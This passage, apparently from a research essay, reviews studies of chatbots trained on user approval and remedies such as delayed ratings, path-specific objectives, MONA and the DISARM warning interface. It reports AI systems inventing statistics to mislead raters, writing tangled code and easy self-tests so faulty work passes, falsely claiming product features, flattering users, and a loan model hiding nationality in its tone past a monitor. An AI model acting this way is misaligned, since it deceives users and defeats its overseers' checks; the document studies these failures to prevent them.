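| Programming, two simple tests | 14.3 points | 31.3%, 45.7% | 29.6%, 47.9% |

In the second row, the raters did worse than chance when judging the trained model's output. Carelessness doesn't explain this, because readers used the full three minutes for both versions, and the students spent slightly longer on the trained model's programs and wrote slightly more tests for them.

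The untrained reading model also invented evidence, but often badly, and it sometimes argued for one answer and then defended the other. The trained model's arguments were consistent, and its invented evidence was more convincing. In one case it made up statistics, and a rater cited them as a reason for agreeing. The trained programming model wrote tangled code that was hard to read, so raters had to rely on their tests. One of its faulty programs passed every test the rater wrote but only 26.8% of the full test set. The untrained model's faulty program for the same problem passed 58.3% of the full set, but its error was easier to find.

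The training made the answers harder to judge, which does not mean that it damaged the raters' judgement in general. The same people judged both versions without knowing which was which, and most of them made more errors on the trained version. Each rater came away with a false belief about a particular answer but kept the same standard, since they still wanted to approve correct answers and earned more for judging correctly. Wen and colleagues did not study whether raters later became more trusting.

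The imperfect reward seems to be the cause. When the researchers trained models on actual correctness, the models became more accurate and their wrong answers misled people far less often. These were small models with about seven billion parameters, and raters with more time might have caught more errors. But many people who rate chatbots spend less than three minutes on a reply, and their ratings feed into training.

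### Hearts and goodbyes at Meta

The raters in that experiment were paid, but Han and colleagues tested Meta's heart-trained chatbot on members of the public, randomly assigning each person to one of three versions. In training, hearts had no weight for the first version, a weight of 0.1 for the second (against 0.7 for helpfulness and 0.3 for safety), and a weight of 0.3 for the third. Each version answered at least a million prompts.

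| Measure | No weight on hearts | Small weight | Larger weight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change in rate of hearts | – | +9.7% | +28% |
| Replies containing "bye" | 0.72% | 2.0% | 2.8% |
| Change in helpfulness score | – | −4% | −16% |

Hearts are so rare that the 28% increase amounts to only about 28 extra hearts for every 100,000 replies.

The most visible change was a more cheerful tone. Hearts increased most in role-playing, relationship support and casual companionship. The version with the larger weight sometimes said goodbye turn after turn, mostly when the user had typed something unclear. The goodbyes came from a pattern in the training data, where users often gave a heart as they ended a conversation, and messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as the average message to get a heart. Both trained versions also asked about half as many follow-up questions as the original.

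People who like cheerful replies gave more hearts to a more cheerful chatbot, which didn't require changing the people. The goodbyes are a less welcome way to earn approval, because the chatbot was bringing on the moment when people tend to give hearts instead of giving them a better conversation. This resembles a telephone service that decides when to ask for a rating. The goodbyes can earn hearts without making anyone believe something false or lower their standards.

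Han and colleagues saw no obvious gaming in the version with the small weight, although its rate of goodbyes had nearly tripled. They also found that new users who gave more hearts on their first day were more likely to be active in their second week. This correlation in existing data may only mean that people who enjoyed the chatbot gave hearts and came back. It doesn't show that training on hearts kept anyone using the chatbot or changed their attitudes.

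### The GPT-4o update of April 2025

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI finished releasing an update to GPT-4o, then the model behind ChatGPT. It started withdrawing the update three days later. The updated model flattered users and, according to OpenAI, also validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions.

Thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings were one of several changes OpenAI introduced, along with more recent data and adjustments to the model's memory of past conversations. Each had looked beneficial when tested separately. OpenAI believes that together they weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy. It says user feedback can favour agreeable replies and probably amplified the problem.

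Before the release, some of OpenAI's expert testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. But its automated tests looked good, it had no specific test for sycophancy, and the small group of users who tried the update seemed to like it. The company gave more weight to those users and released the model, which it now calls the wrong decision. The users' approval was weak evidence that the answers were better, because the model had been trained to win that kind of approval.

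OpenAI said in its first statement, reproduced in *Sycophancy in GPT-4o* (2025), that it had "focused too much on short-term feedback" and hadn't fully considered how people's use of ChatGPT develops over time. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI employee quoted in *gpt 4o sycophancy post mortem*, thinks it is risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

This is the best-known example of user ratings going wrong in a real product, but it was not a controlled experiment. OpenAI changed several things at once and called its explanation an early assessment, so nobody outside the company can say how much of the sycophancy came from the thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI also described what the model wrote but not how it affected users. Someone whose anger the chatbot fuelled may have calmed down the next day or acted on it, and ratings don't show which.

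### Raters who came back after two years

The experiment by Kirk and colleagues is better suited to isolating the effect of training on ratings. In 2023, 1,500 people rated the replies of various chatbots. The researchers used these ratings to train two versions of an eight-billion-parameter Llama model, one on everyone's ratings together and one with an adjustment for each individual. In 2025, 530 of the same people compared both versions with the original model and with one that received a description of the user, without knowing which was which.

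On a 100-point scale, people rated the version trained on everyone's ratings 4.3 points above the original and the individual version 5.8 points above it. An automated grader also rated the trained versions half a point more sycophantic on a ten-point scale and 0.63 points more inclined to present themselves as a friend.

Training on approval improved the replies in some ways as well as making them more flattering. Among replies of equal length, ratings were 2.25 points higher for each extra point of sycophancy and 4.88 points higher for each extra point of specificity, meaning concrete advice suited to the user. The trained versions scored 0.46 points higher on specificity. By a rough calculation, their extra sycophancy accounts for about one point of their rating advantage and their extra specificity for about two. Much of the rest seems to come from their longer replies.

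The training used ratings from 2023, so the models learned what people had liked then. They could not discover by trial and error what would change those people. There are slight signs of mutual influence within a conversation. When the chatbot's sycophancy rose by one point, the user's rose by about 0.06 points in the next message. But real users were hardly ever sycophantic, and this correlation could have other causes.

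The same participants provide some evidence against large long-term shifts. The share who used chatbots every day rose from 5% to 32% between the two studies, but when the researchers showed them what they had written in 2023 about how an AI should behave, 92% said it still reflected their preferences. People may find it easier to endorse their own words than to notice a change in themselves. Nearly half also edited what they had written, though most edits were small. Only a wish for personalised guidance became significantly more common as a theme.

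### Three weeks with an agreeable chatbot

*Sycophantic AI makes human interaction feel more effortful and less satisfying* (Ibrahim, Hafner and colleagues, 2026) reports a three-week study of how sycophancy affects people over time. Most of the 1,364 American participants discussed personal matters, such as relationships and careers, with a chatbot every other day, while the rest had no chatbot. The researchers instructed some chatbots to agree with the user, some to stay neutral and some to challenge the user. Because the sycophancy came from these instructions and not from training on approval, the study addresses its effects but not its origin.

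Compared with the neutral group, people with the agreeable chatbot became more inclined to take personal problems to it relative to friends and family, by 0.37 points on a seven-point scale. They were also a little less satisfied with their dealings with other people, scoring 5.51 against 5.70. These changes are small, but they lasted beyond single conversations. The chatbot kept no memory between sessions, so whatever carried over did so in the user. The study covers only the period of use, so it doesn't show what happens after people stop.

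Several expected effects did not appear. The agreeable chatbot didn't significantly affect how much time people spent with others, how understood they felt by them, or how intellectually humble they were. Its users didn't become more certain of their views than the neutral group did. In a separate experiment with 1,099 participants, one conversation with a sycophantic chatbot about a conflict didn't make people blame the other person more.

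People rated the agreeable chatbot higher from the start, but there is little sign that repeated flattery made them easier to please in general. In ratings after each session over three weeks, they reported feeling increasingly understood by it, and the increase was steeper than in the neutral group. None of the other session ratings rose, including how helpful the conversation was and how good people felt afterwards.

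Another 500 participants had a short conversation with an unlabelled chatbot of each type, and 54.6% most wanted to continue with the sycophantic one. Those who chose it more often said that it understood them best and was easiest to talk to, while those who chose the challenging chatbot more often praised its objectivity. A company that trained its model on such choices would make it more likely to agree with users.

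Evidence is mixed on whether sycophantic AI makes users more certain of their beliefs. *A Rational Analysis of the Effects of Sycophantic AI* (2026) reports that when an AI system selects information to fit a user's hypothesis, the user becomes more confident in it without getting any closer to the truth. Ibrahim and colleagues found no such increase compared with the neutral chatbot. Their participants talked about personal dilemmas, where an agreeable listener may offer comfort but little new evidence. Someone testing a hypothesis may be easier to mislead because the AI's answers look like data.

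### Approval in everyday conversations

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, looked for harmful influence in 1.5 million conversations with Claude, Anthropic's chatbot. They had a program flag conversations that could lead users to false beliefs, to value judgements that weren't really their own, or to actions at odds with their values. Severe cases were rare, and even the most common kind, a severe risk of false beliefs, appeared in fewer than one conversation in a thousand.

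Among rated conversations, those with a moderate or severe risk received more thumbs-up than average. Sharma and colleagues also tested a reward model trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless replies. It did not reliably discourage riskier replies and sometimes scored them above less risky ones.

In some conversations, users regretted sending messages that Claude had written for them, with remarks such as "it wasn't me". A thumbs-up given when the draft arrived would have counted in favour of a reply that the user came to regret.

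None of this shows that Claude learned the behaviour from thumbs-up ratings. People looking for confirmation may both ask for it and rate it highly, in which case the chatbot satisfied a preference they already had. Risky conversations also became more common in the rated data between late 2024 and late 2025, but Sharma and colleagues don't know why. Different people may have been leaving ratings, or users may have come to trust the chatbot more.

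### Is sycophancy manipulation?

A defender of agreeable chatbots can reply that sycophancy isn't manipulation, because it doesn't move people towards anything. *DISARM-ing the Hidden Puppetmaster* (Smith, Eslami and colleagues, 2026) defines AI manipulation as covertly steering someone towards an objective that is hidden from them, and a chatbot that agrees with everyone would seem to have no such objective.

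Users sometimes notice sycophancy, and a person who recognizes the flattery and still enjoys it is hardly being deceived. *User Detection and Response Patterns of Sycophantic Behavior in Conversational AI* (2026) describes users who notice it and correctly suspect that training on approval encourages it. Some of them stop conversing with the chatbot and use it only for practical tasks.

The reply works for Meta's cheerful tone and for many harmless compliments people enjoy. It doesn't cover false reports of a booking or invented statistics supporting a wrong answer. The traveller wanted a ticket and the rater wanted to judge correctly, but the model gave neither of them what they wanted.

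Agreement with a mistaken user is harder to classify. The man already wants to stop taking his blood-pressure tablets, so the chatbot doesn't need to steer him. But he wanted a second opinion, and the chatbot gives him his own opinion back as if it were independent advice, which the trickery account counts as manipulation. Knowing that chatbots tend to flatter may not help him much, since he can't tell which answers are affected. Smith and colleagues allow that training that rewards agreement can lead to manipulation that nobody planned.

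The reply also treats each conversation separately. A single agreeable answer may not change a person's views, but Ibrahim and colleagues found that three weeks of such answers slightly changed where people wanted to go for advice, without anyone having to persuade them.

*Evaluating Language Models for Harmful Manipulation* (2026) separates two measurements needed to settle the question: how often a model uses manipulative techniques, and whether those techniques change people's beliefs and behaviour. Williams and colleagues measured the first in a model trained on ratings from simulated users. Ibrahim and colleagues measured lasting effects on real people, but their chatbot was following instructions. A direct test would repeatedly retrain a chatbot on the approval of real users, then check whether those users had changed. Williams and colleagues considered retraining on real people's feedback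 but judged it very costly and, for conversations about addiction and violence, possibly unethical.

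## Remedies that still allow helpful steering

ELVIS steered callers by telling them "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options", and it understood them better as a result. A good remedy for manipulation allows such prompts but removes whatever a system gains by changing how users judge it. Designers can try to do this by changing the reward, the judge, the sentences available to the system, or what users know about the system.

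### Rewarding results instead of ratings

The most direct remedy is to reward a result that a program can check, as NJFun's designers did. In the bus example, priming increased this kind of reward, but flattery did not.

This requires someone to know what the caller wanted, which is difficult. A public service could look for indirect signs of success, such as callers not ringing back within the hour, but the system might then learn to discourage people from calling again. For many chatbot conversations, such as one about whether to leave a partner, no record shows whether the advice was good.

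When only the user can judge, designers can at least wait for feedback until the user knows how things turned out. *RLHS* (Liang, Hu and colleagues, 2025) tested this with a shopping chatbot. Customers needed a product with a particular feature, such as a television with 8K resolution, and had to ask the chatbot which of three products had it. One version learned from ratings given at the end of the conversation. Another learned from ratings given after customers had decided whether to buy and found out whether the product was suitable. During training, a larger language model played the customers and simulated the outcomes.

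As training with immediate ratings went on, the simulated customers became more satisfied but made worse purchases. The chatbot had learned to claim features that the products lacked. The researchers then tested both methods on 200 people. In the table, a purchase scores 1 if it is the cheapest suitable product, less if it is a more expensive suitable one, and −1 if it is unsuitable, while buying nothing scores 0. The regret rate is based on whether buyers chose to return the product.

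| Measure | Trained on immediate ratings | Trained on ratings after the outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Rating straight after the conversation (1–5) | 3.74 | 3.69 |
| Rating after learning the outcome (1–5) | 2.65 | 3.71 |
| Average value of the purchase | −0.16 | 0.43 |
| Regret rate | 64% | 23% |

A company that collected only immediate ratings would have thought the two chatbots were equally good. For the first chatbot, those ratings did not correlate significantly with the value of the purchase.

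Delayed ratings prevent a system from gaining by misleading users about the outcome, if users learn the truth before they rate. But users still rate by their own standards, so a system could gain by making them more lenient if the effect lasted until they rated. Delay is also impractical when the consequences take years, as they might for the man who stops his blood-pressure tablets. Simulating the outcome avoids the wait. Liang and colleagues argue that even inaccurate simulations give the chatbot no incentive to deceive, as long as the simulations don't depend on what it told the user. They acknowledge that a simple simulation may miss complicated long-term effects.

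### Asking someone else to judge

A bus company could have a reviewer rate its dialogue system after seeing the caller's request and the system's answer, but not the closing remark. Flattery in that remark would then have no effect on the rating, while restrictive prompts would still raise it by producing better answers. The company would have to pay reviewers and get callers' permission to share recordings, and a reviewer might still misunderstand what a caller wanted.

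The separation fails if the system can influence the judge as well. The raters in Wen and colleagues' experiment didn't need the answers, but the model's arguments misled them because they had to assess those arguments. The model that screened conversations for Williams and colleagues also let subtler deception through. In their 2025 paper on MONA, a training method, Farquhar and colleagues warn that letting a system explain its action before the judge decides can make such exploitation more likely. A reviewer should therefore rely on the log and the result where possible, rather than on the system's account of them.

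A cleverer judge doesn't necessarily help. Farquhar and colleagues consider a prediction market where traders bet on how much reward an action will lead to. Traders who noticed that a system was about to cheat successfully would bet on a high reward, because they profit from accurate predictions. The market would then recommend the cheating, and the people relying on it might never learn why.

### Limiting what the system can say

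Designers can also take away the means of manipulation. NJFun's designers wrote all its prompts by hand, so it could not have flattered callers even if flattery would have raised its ratings. In their 2023 paper on manipulation, Carroll and colleagues count restricting a system's actions as a way to remove its incentive to influence people. They contrast this with hiding the incentive by training the system as if its output had no effect on certain parts of the user's state.

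Restrictions work best when designers know which actions are risky and there are few ways to bring about a given result. For example, a program that manages a data centre can act freely within limits that engineers consider safe. But a chatbot can flatter someone in countless ways, and limiting it to approved sentences would remove most of its usefulness.

A company could instead keep fixed only the part of the conversation around the rating, including the closing message, the request for feedback and its timing. This would prevent the flattering close and stop a service from hanging up before dissatisfied callers could rate it. It wouldn't have stopped Meta's chatbot from saying goodbye to earn hearts, because users could attach a heart to any reply.

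### Ignoring the reward that comes from changing the user

Farquhar, Carey and Everitt (2022), in *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives*, propose a way of hiding an incentive. Designers first identify what the paper calls the delicate part of the state. This is a part for which it is hard to write a good reward and which is vulnerable to deliberate influence, such as a person's political beliefs. They then estimate what that part would have been if the system had taken a harmless default action. Finally, they score each action as if the delicate part had that value, while letting everything else respond normally:

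value of *a* = E[*r*(*a*, *Z*₀)]

Here *a* is the action, *r* is the reward, and *Z*₀ is the state the delicate part would have been in after the default action.

The paper illustrates this with an agent rewarded for reaching an ice cream before it melts. The long path earns 1 point and the short path earns 10, but a person is standing on the short path beside a river. An ordinary learner pushes the person into the river and collects 10 points. Under a path-specific objective that treats the person's position as delicate, the agent calculates its reward as if the person were still on the path. Pushing then gains nothing, so the agent takes the long path. If the person falls in for some other reason, the agent takes the short path.

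In the bus example, the designers could treat the caller's standard as delicate, with a neutral prompt and no flattery as the default. Every successful call would then count as a 4 and every failed one as a 2, whatever the system said at the end. Flattery would earn 3.2 instead of 3.7, which is no more than the neutral prompt earns. Priming would still earn 3.4. If the designers also treated the caller's words as delicate, priming would drop to 3.2, and the system would have no reason to use it. The designers must therefore decide for themselves which parts are delicate, and the method permits helpful steering only if they choose carefully.

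Adding flattery to priming would also earn 3.4, so the system would have no incentive to add or avoid it. A chatbot that had learned to flatter from the text it was trained to imitate would have no incentive to stop.

#### Estimating the unchanged user

Farquhar and colleagues suggest three ways to estimate what the delicate part would have been:

- Simulate what would have happened under a trusted policy. For the bus service, this could be one that always ends with a neutral question.
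- Use a rule for how the delicate part usually develops, for example that regular callers become a little stricter each month.
- Assume that it stays as it was at the start.

They tested all three on the simulated news recommender from Krueger and colleagues' study, treating readers' interests as delicate but not their loyalty to the service. Readers' interests changed less than under ordinary training, while the recommendations remained about as accurate. Training time increased by less than 15%. The simulated trusted policy did slightly better than the two simpler estimates.

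Readers' interests still changed, even with random recommendations, because the simulation assumed that people become more interested in whatever they see. Removing an incentive makes a system safe only if the system's unintended side effects are harmless, a property that Farquhar and colleagues call stability. In their example, the content that most interests a user also happens to be radicalising. A recommender with no incentive to change this user's views would still change them. Similarly, if Lopes and colleagues' primes made callers think the system was faster, a path-specific objective would stop rewarding that mistaken impression, but the system would keep using the primes as long as they improved recognition.

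The estimates are also hard to check, because a caller who has heard the flattering close can't give the rating they would have given without it. For effects that unfold over several steps, designers generally can't get the missing figure from experiments alone, so they need a simulator or further assumptions about how people respond.

Some older proposals are versions of the same idea. In one, decoupled approval, the judge rates an action other than the one the system took. For instance, a caller might hear flattery and then rate a description of another way to handle the call. If the flattery made the caller more generous, the extra points would go to the alternative rather than the flattery. Paid raters could do this more easily than a caller hurrying to catch a bus.

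### Penalising changes in what users want

A path-specific objective only stops rewarding a system for changing the user, whereas a penalty can lower its reward for doing so. In *Estimating and Penalizing Induced Preference Shifts in Recommender Systems*, Carroll, Dragan and colleagues (2022) first trained a model on records of what simulated users had seen and chosen, to predict how their preferences would develop under a new recommender. They then defined "safe shifts" as preference changes they were willing to trust. These were either no change at all or the change that would occur if users saw random recommendations, which approximated having no recommender.

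The new reward was the sum of three scores for each item a user chose, based on the user's current preferences, their initial preferences, and the preferences they would have developed with random recommendations. The table shows the results for recommenders with a long horizon, in a test where the researchers knew the users' true preferences.

| Preferences used to score the items | Without the penalty | With the penalty |
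|---|---|---|
| Current | 7.49 | 5.28 |
| Initial | −0.08 | 6.21 |
| After random recommendations | −1.09 | 4.57 |
| Total | 6.33 | 16.05 |

Without the penalty, the recommender changed users so much that its choices had negative value by their original preferences. The penalty corrected this, but the first score, which companies usually try to raise, fell by 30%. The paper describes this loss as slight, but a company might disagree. The higher total is weak evidence that users were better off, because the second recommender was trained to maximise that total.

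In practice, designers would have to rely on the model's predictions instead of true preferences. Training on those predictions worked nearly as well, with a true total of 15.52. But for a recommender without the penalty, the model estimated a total of 7.17 when the true total was 3.36, so a company relying on the model could have underestimated the damage. All the users were simulated, and Carroll and colleagues had set up the simulation so that a recommender would earn more reward by changing their preferences.

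This kind of penalty may not stop flattery. Suppose the bus service adds the caller's actual rating to the ratings they would have given by their initial standard and by the standard they would have developed naturally. Suppose also that their standard would not have changed naturally. Priming alone scores 3.4 + 3.4 + 3.4 = 10.2, while priming with flattery scores 3.85 + 3.4 + 3.4 = 10.65, so the system still gains by flattering. The recommender lost points because changing its users meant showing them things they had originally disliked, but a kind word at the end of a call doesn't change which bus the caller gets. The designers would have to penalise the gap between actual and original ratings more heavily, so that the penalty for flattery exceeded the gain.

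They would also need a baseline for how callers' standards develop on their own. Random recommendations might serve as one for a news service, but having a telephone system say random things would reveal little about how callers normally come to judge a telephone system.

Even with a good baseline, a penalty can apply to welcome changes. In their 2024 paper on changing preferences, Carroll and colleagues point out that influencing the user may be the main purpose of a teaching program or a therapy chatbot. A penalty on all unusual changes would penalise a teaching program for getting a student interested in algebra.

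### Short horizons with approval for each step

A learner that considers only its next reward gains nothing from flattery that takes effect in a later call. But it also has no reason to use prompts that help only later. "Say Read, Summarize, or say Help for more options" earns nothing by itself and pays off when the system understands the caller's next answer. MONA keeps the short horizon but adds a second reward, which is an overseer's estimate of how much the step will help later on:

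reward for a step = immediate reward + approval

An overseer who understands that narrow questions help the recogniser can approve the prompt. The system can therefore learn multi-step plans, as long as the overseer sees why each step is useful.

Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary training using the same rewards. In one experiment, a language model wrote ten test cases for a programming task and then a program to pass them. With ordinary training, it learned to write correct but very easy tests, which its programs passed without solving the task properly. With MONA, its programs scored lower on its own tests but higher on independent ones.

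In another experiment, a model rewrote a loan application without the applicant's nationality and then decided on the loan from the rewritten version. The researchers built the data so that nationality always predicted the right decision, while the applicant's cash flow predicted it only 70% of the time. The ordinary model learned to convey the nationality through its tone, describing the same finances more doubtfully for an English applicant than for a Welsh one. A monitor looking for mentions of nationality did not detect this. With MONA, changing the nationality made no difference to the decision.

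The hidden signals returned when the researchers based approval on what happened next. They had a fixed copy of the model complete the loan decision and used the resulting score as the approval. The system learned to pass nationality to that copy. Farquhar and colleagues conclude that the overseer should predict whether a step will help rather than wait to see the result.

Liang and colleagues recommend nearly the opposite. They want judges to know the outcome, because a chatbot can distort people's predictions. Farquhar and colleagues want judges to predict the outcome, because a system can rig it over several steps. Which danger is greater depends on the task. The shopping chatbot's customers had little information beyond what it told them, so learning the truth helped. In the loan task, the outcome looked good because the model had cheated.

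MONA doesn't remove the gain from flattery within a single step, and the paper lists sycophancy as a problem MONA can't solve. For the bus service, MONA's effect largely depends on what counts as a step. If the closing remark and the request for a rating are separate steps, the rating counts only towards the request, and the remark needs the overseer's approval. If the system says both in one step, the rating counts towards the remark too, so the system still gains from flattery.

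The method also rules out good strategies that nobody understands. AlphaGo beat a champion at the board game Go partly with a move that experts first took for a mistake, and an overseer would probably not have approved it. An overseer might also reject the bus service's question "Where do you want to go to?", which helped callers in Pittsburgh for reasons that remain unclear. In January 2025, Farquhar and colleagues advised against using MONA on the systems of the time, because people could still detect and correct most failures. They recommended it mainly for future systems whose plans people can't evaluate, and for cases where even rare hidden failures would be unacceptable.

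### Telling users that a system is steering them

Designers can also tell users what a system is doing and let them make up their own minds. Callers would probably still say "next" if they knew why the service preferred it, but flattery would do less to improve the system's metric once they knew its purpose.

Smith and colleagues tested disclosure with 488 people. Each participant asked for advice on a topic such as managing money from a chatbot that the researchers had secretly instructed to steer people towards a harmful aim, such as risky investments. About half used an ordinary chat window, and the others used DISARM, an interface that interrupted after the chatbot's third reply to warn that the chatbot could be manipulative. It also labelled replies that applied emotional, cognitive or social pressure, and users could click on them to see the suspicious phrase, the tactic and the hidden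 aim it might serve.

Before and after the conversation, participants rated how true they thought a relevant statement was, from 0 to 100. Those with the ordinary window moved an average of 15.3 points towards the belief the chatbot was promoting, compared with 3.3 points for those with DISARM, a reduction of 78%. Confidence in their answers rose by about 11 points in both groups.

DISARM users also thought the advice was more biased and the chatbot less ethical. They were less inclined to follow the advice, but their trust in the chatbot's intentions fell more. Many didn't resist openly. About 40% of their messages continued the conversation, and fewer than 5% challenged the chatbot's motives.

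This is good evidence that detailed warnings can protect people during a conversation, but DISARM didn't have to detect the manipulation. The chatbot planned each tactic before writing its reply, and the interface read the plan. When the researchers tried to identify tactics from the text alone, two human readers agreed only moderately with each other, and a language model's agreement with them, corrected for chance, was at most 0.106, where 1 would be perfect. A chatbot that has learned to manipulate from ratings may have no such plan to read. The one Williams and colleagues trained nearly always described its harmful advice as good for the user.

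The experiment also had no group that used DISARM with an honest chatbot, so the results don't show whether participants became better at recognising manipulation or distrusted everything after the warning. If they distrusted everything, similar warnings could also put people off good advice. The researchers tested the warning, labels and explanations only as a package and only in one session, so it isn't clear which of them helped or whether people would start to ignore them over time.

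Simpler disclosures have had mixed results. Smith and colleagues cite studies in which people who learned of an adviser's conflict of interest still gave the biased advice too much weight, or felt more pressure to follow advice they distrusted. DISARM may have worked better because it pointed to particular phrases and explained their likely effect.

A system that keeps learning from the ratings of people who have seen such warnings will be rewarded for any tactic the warnings miss. Smith and colleagues therefore want the system itself to respond when users object, for example by dropping its hidden aim or presenting other views. They also worry that a protective interface could make people feel safe continuing to talk to a manipulative chatbot when they would do better to leave. Their experiment couldn't show how many would have left, because every participant had to send at least seven messages.
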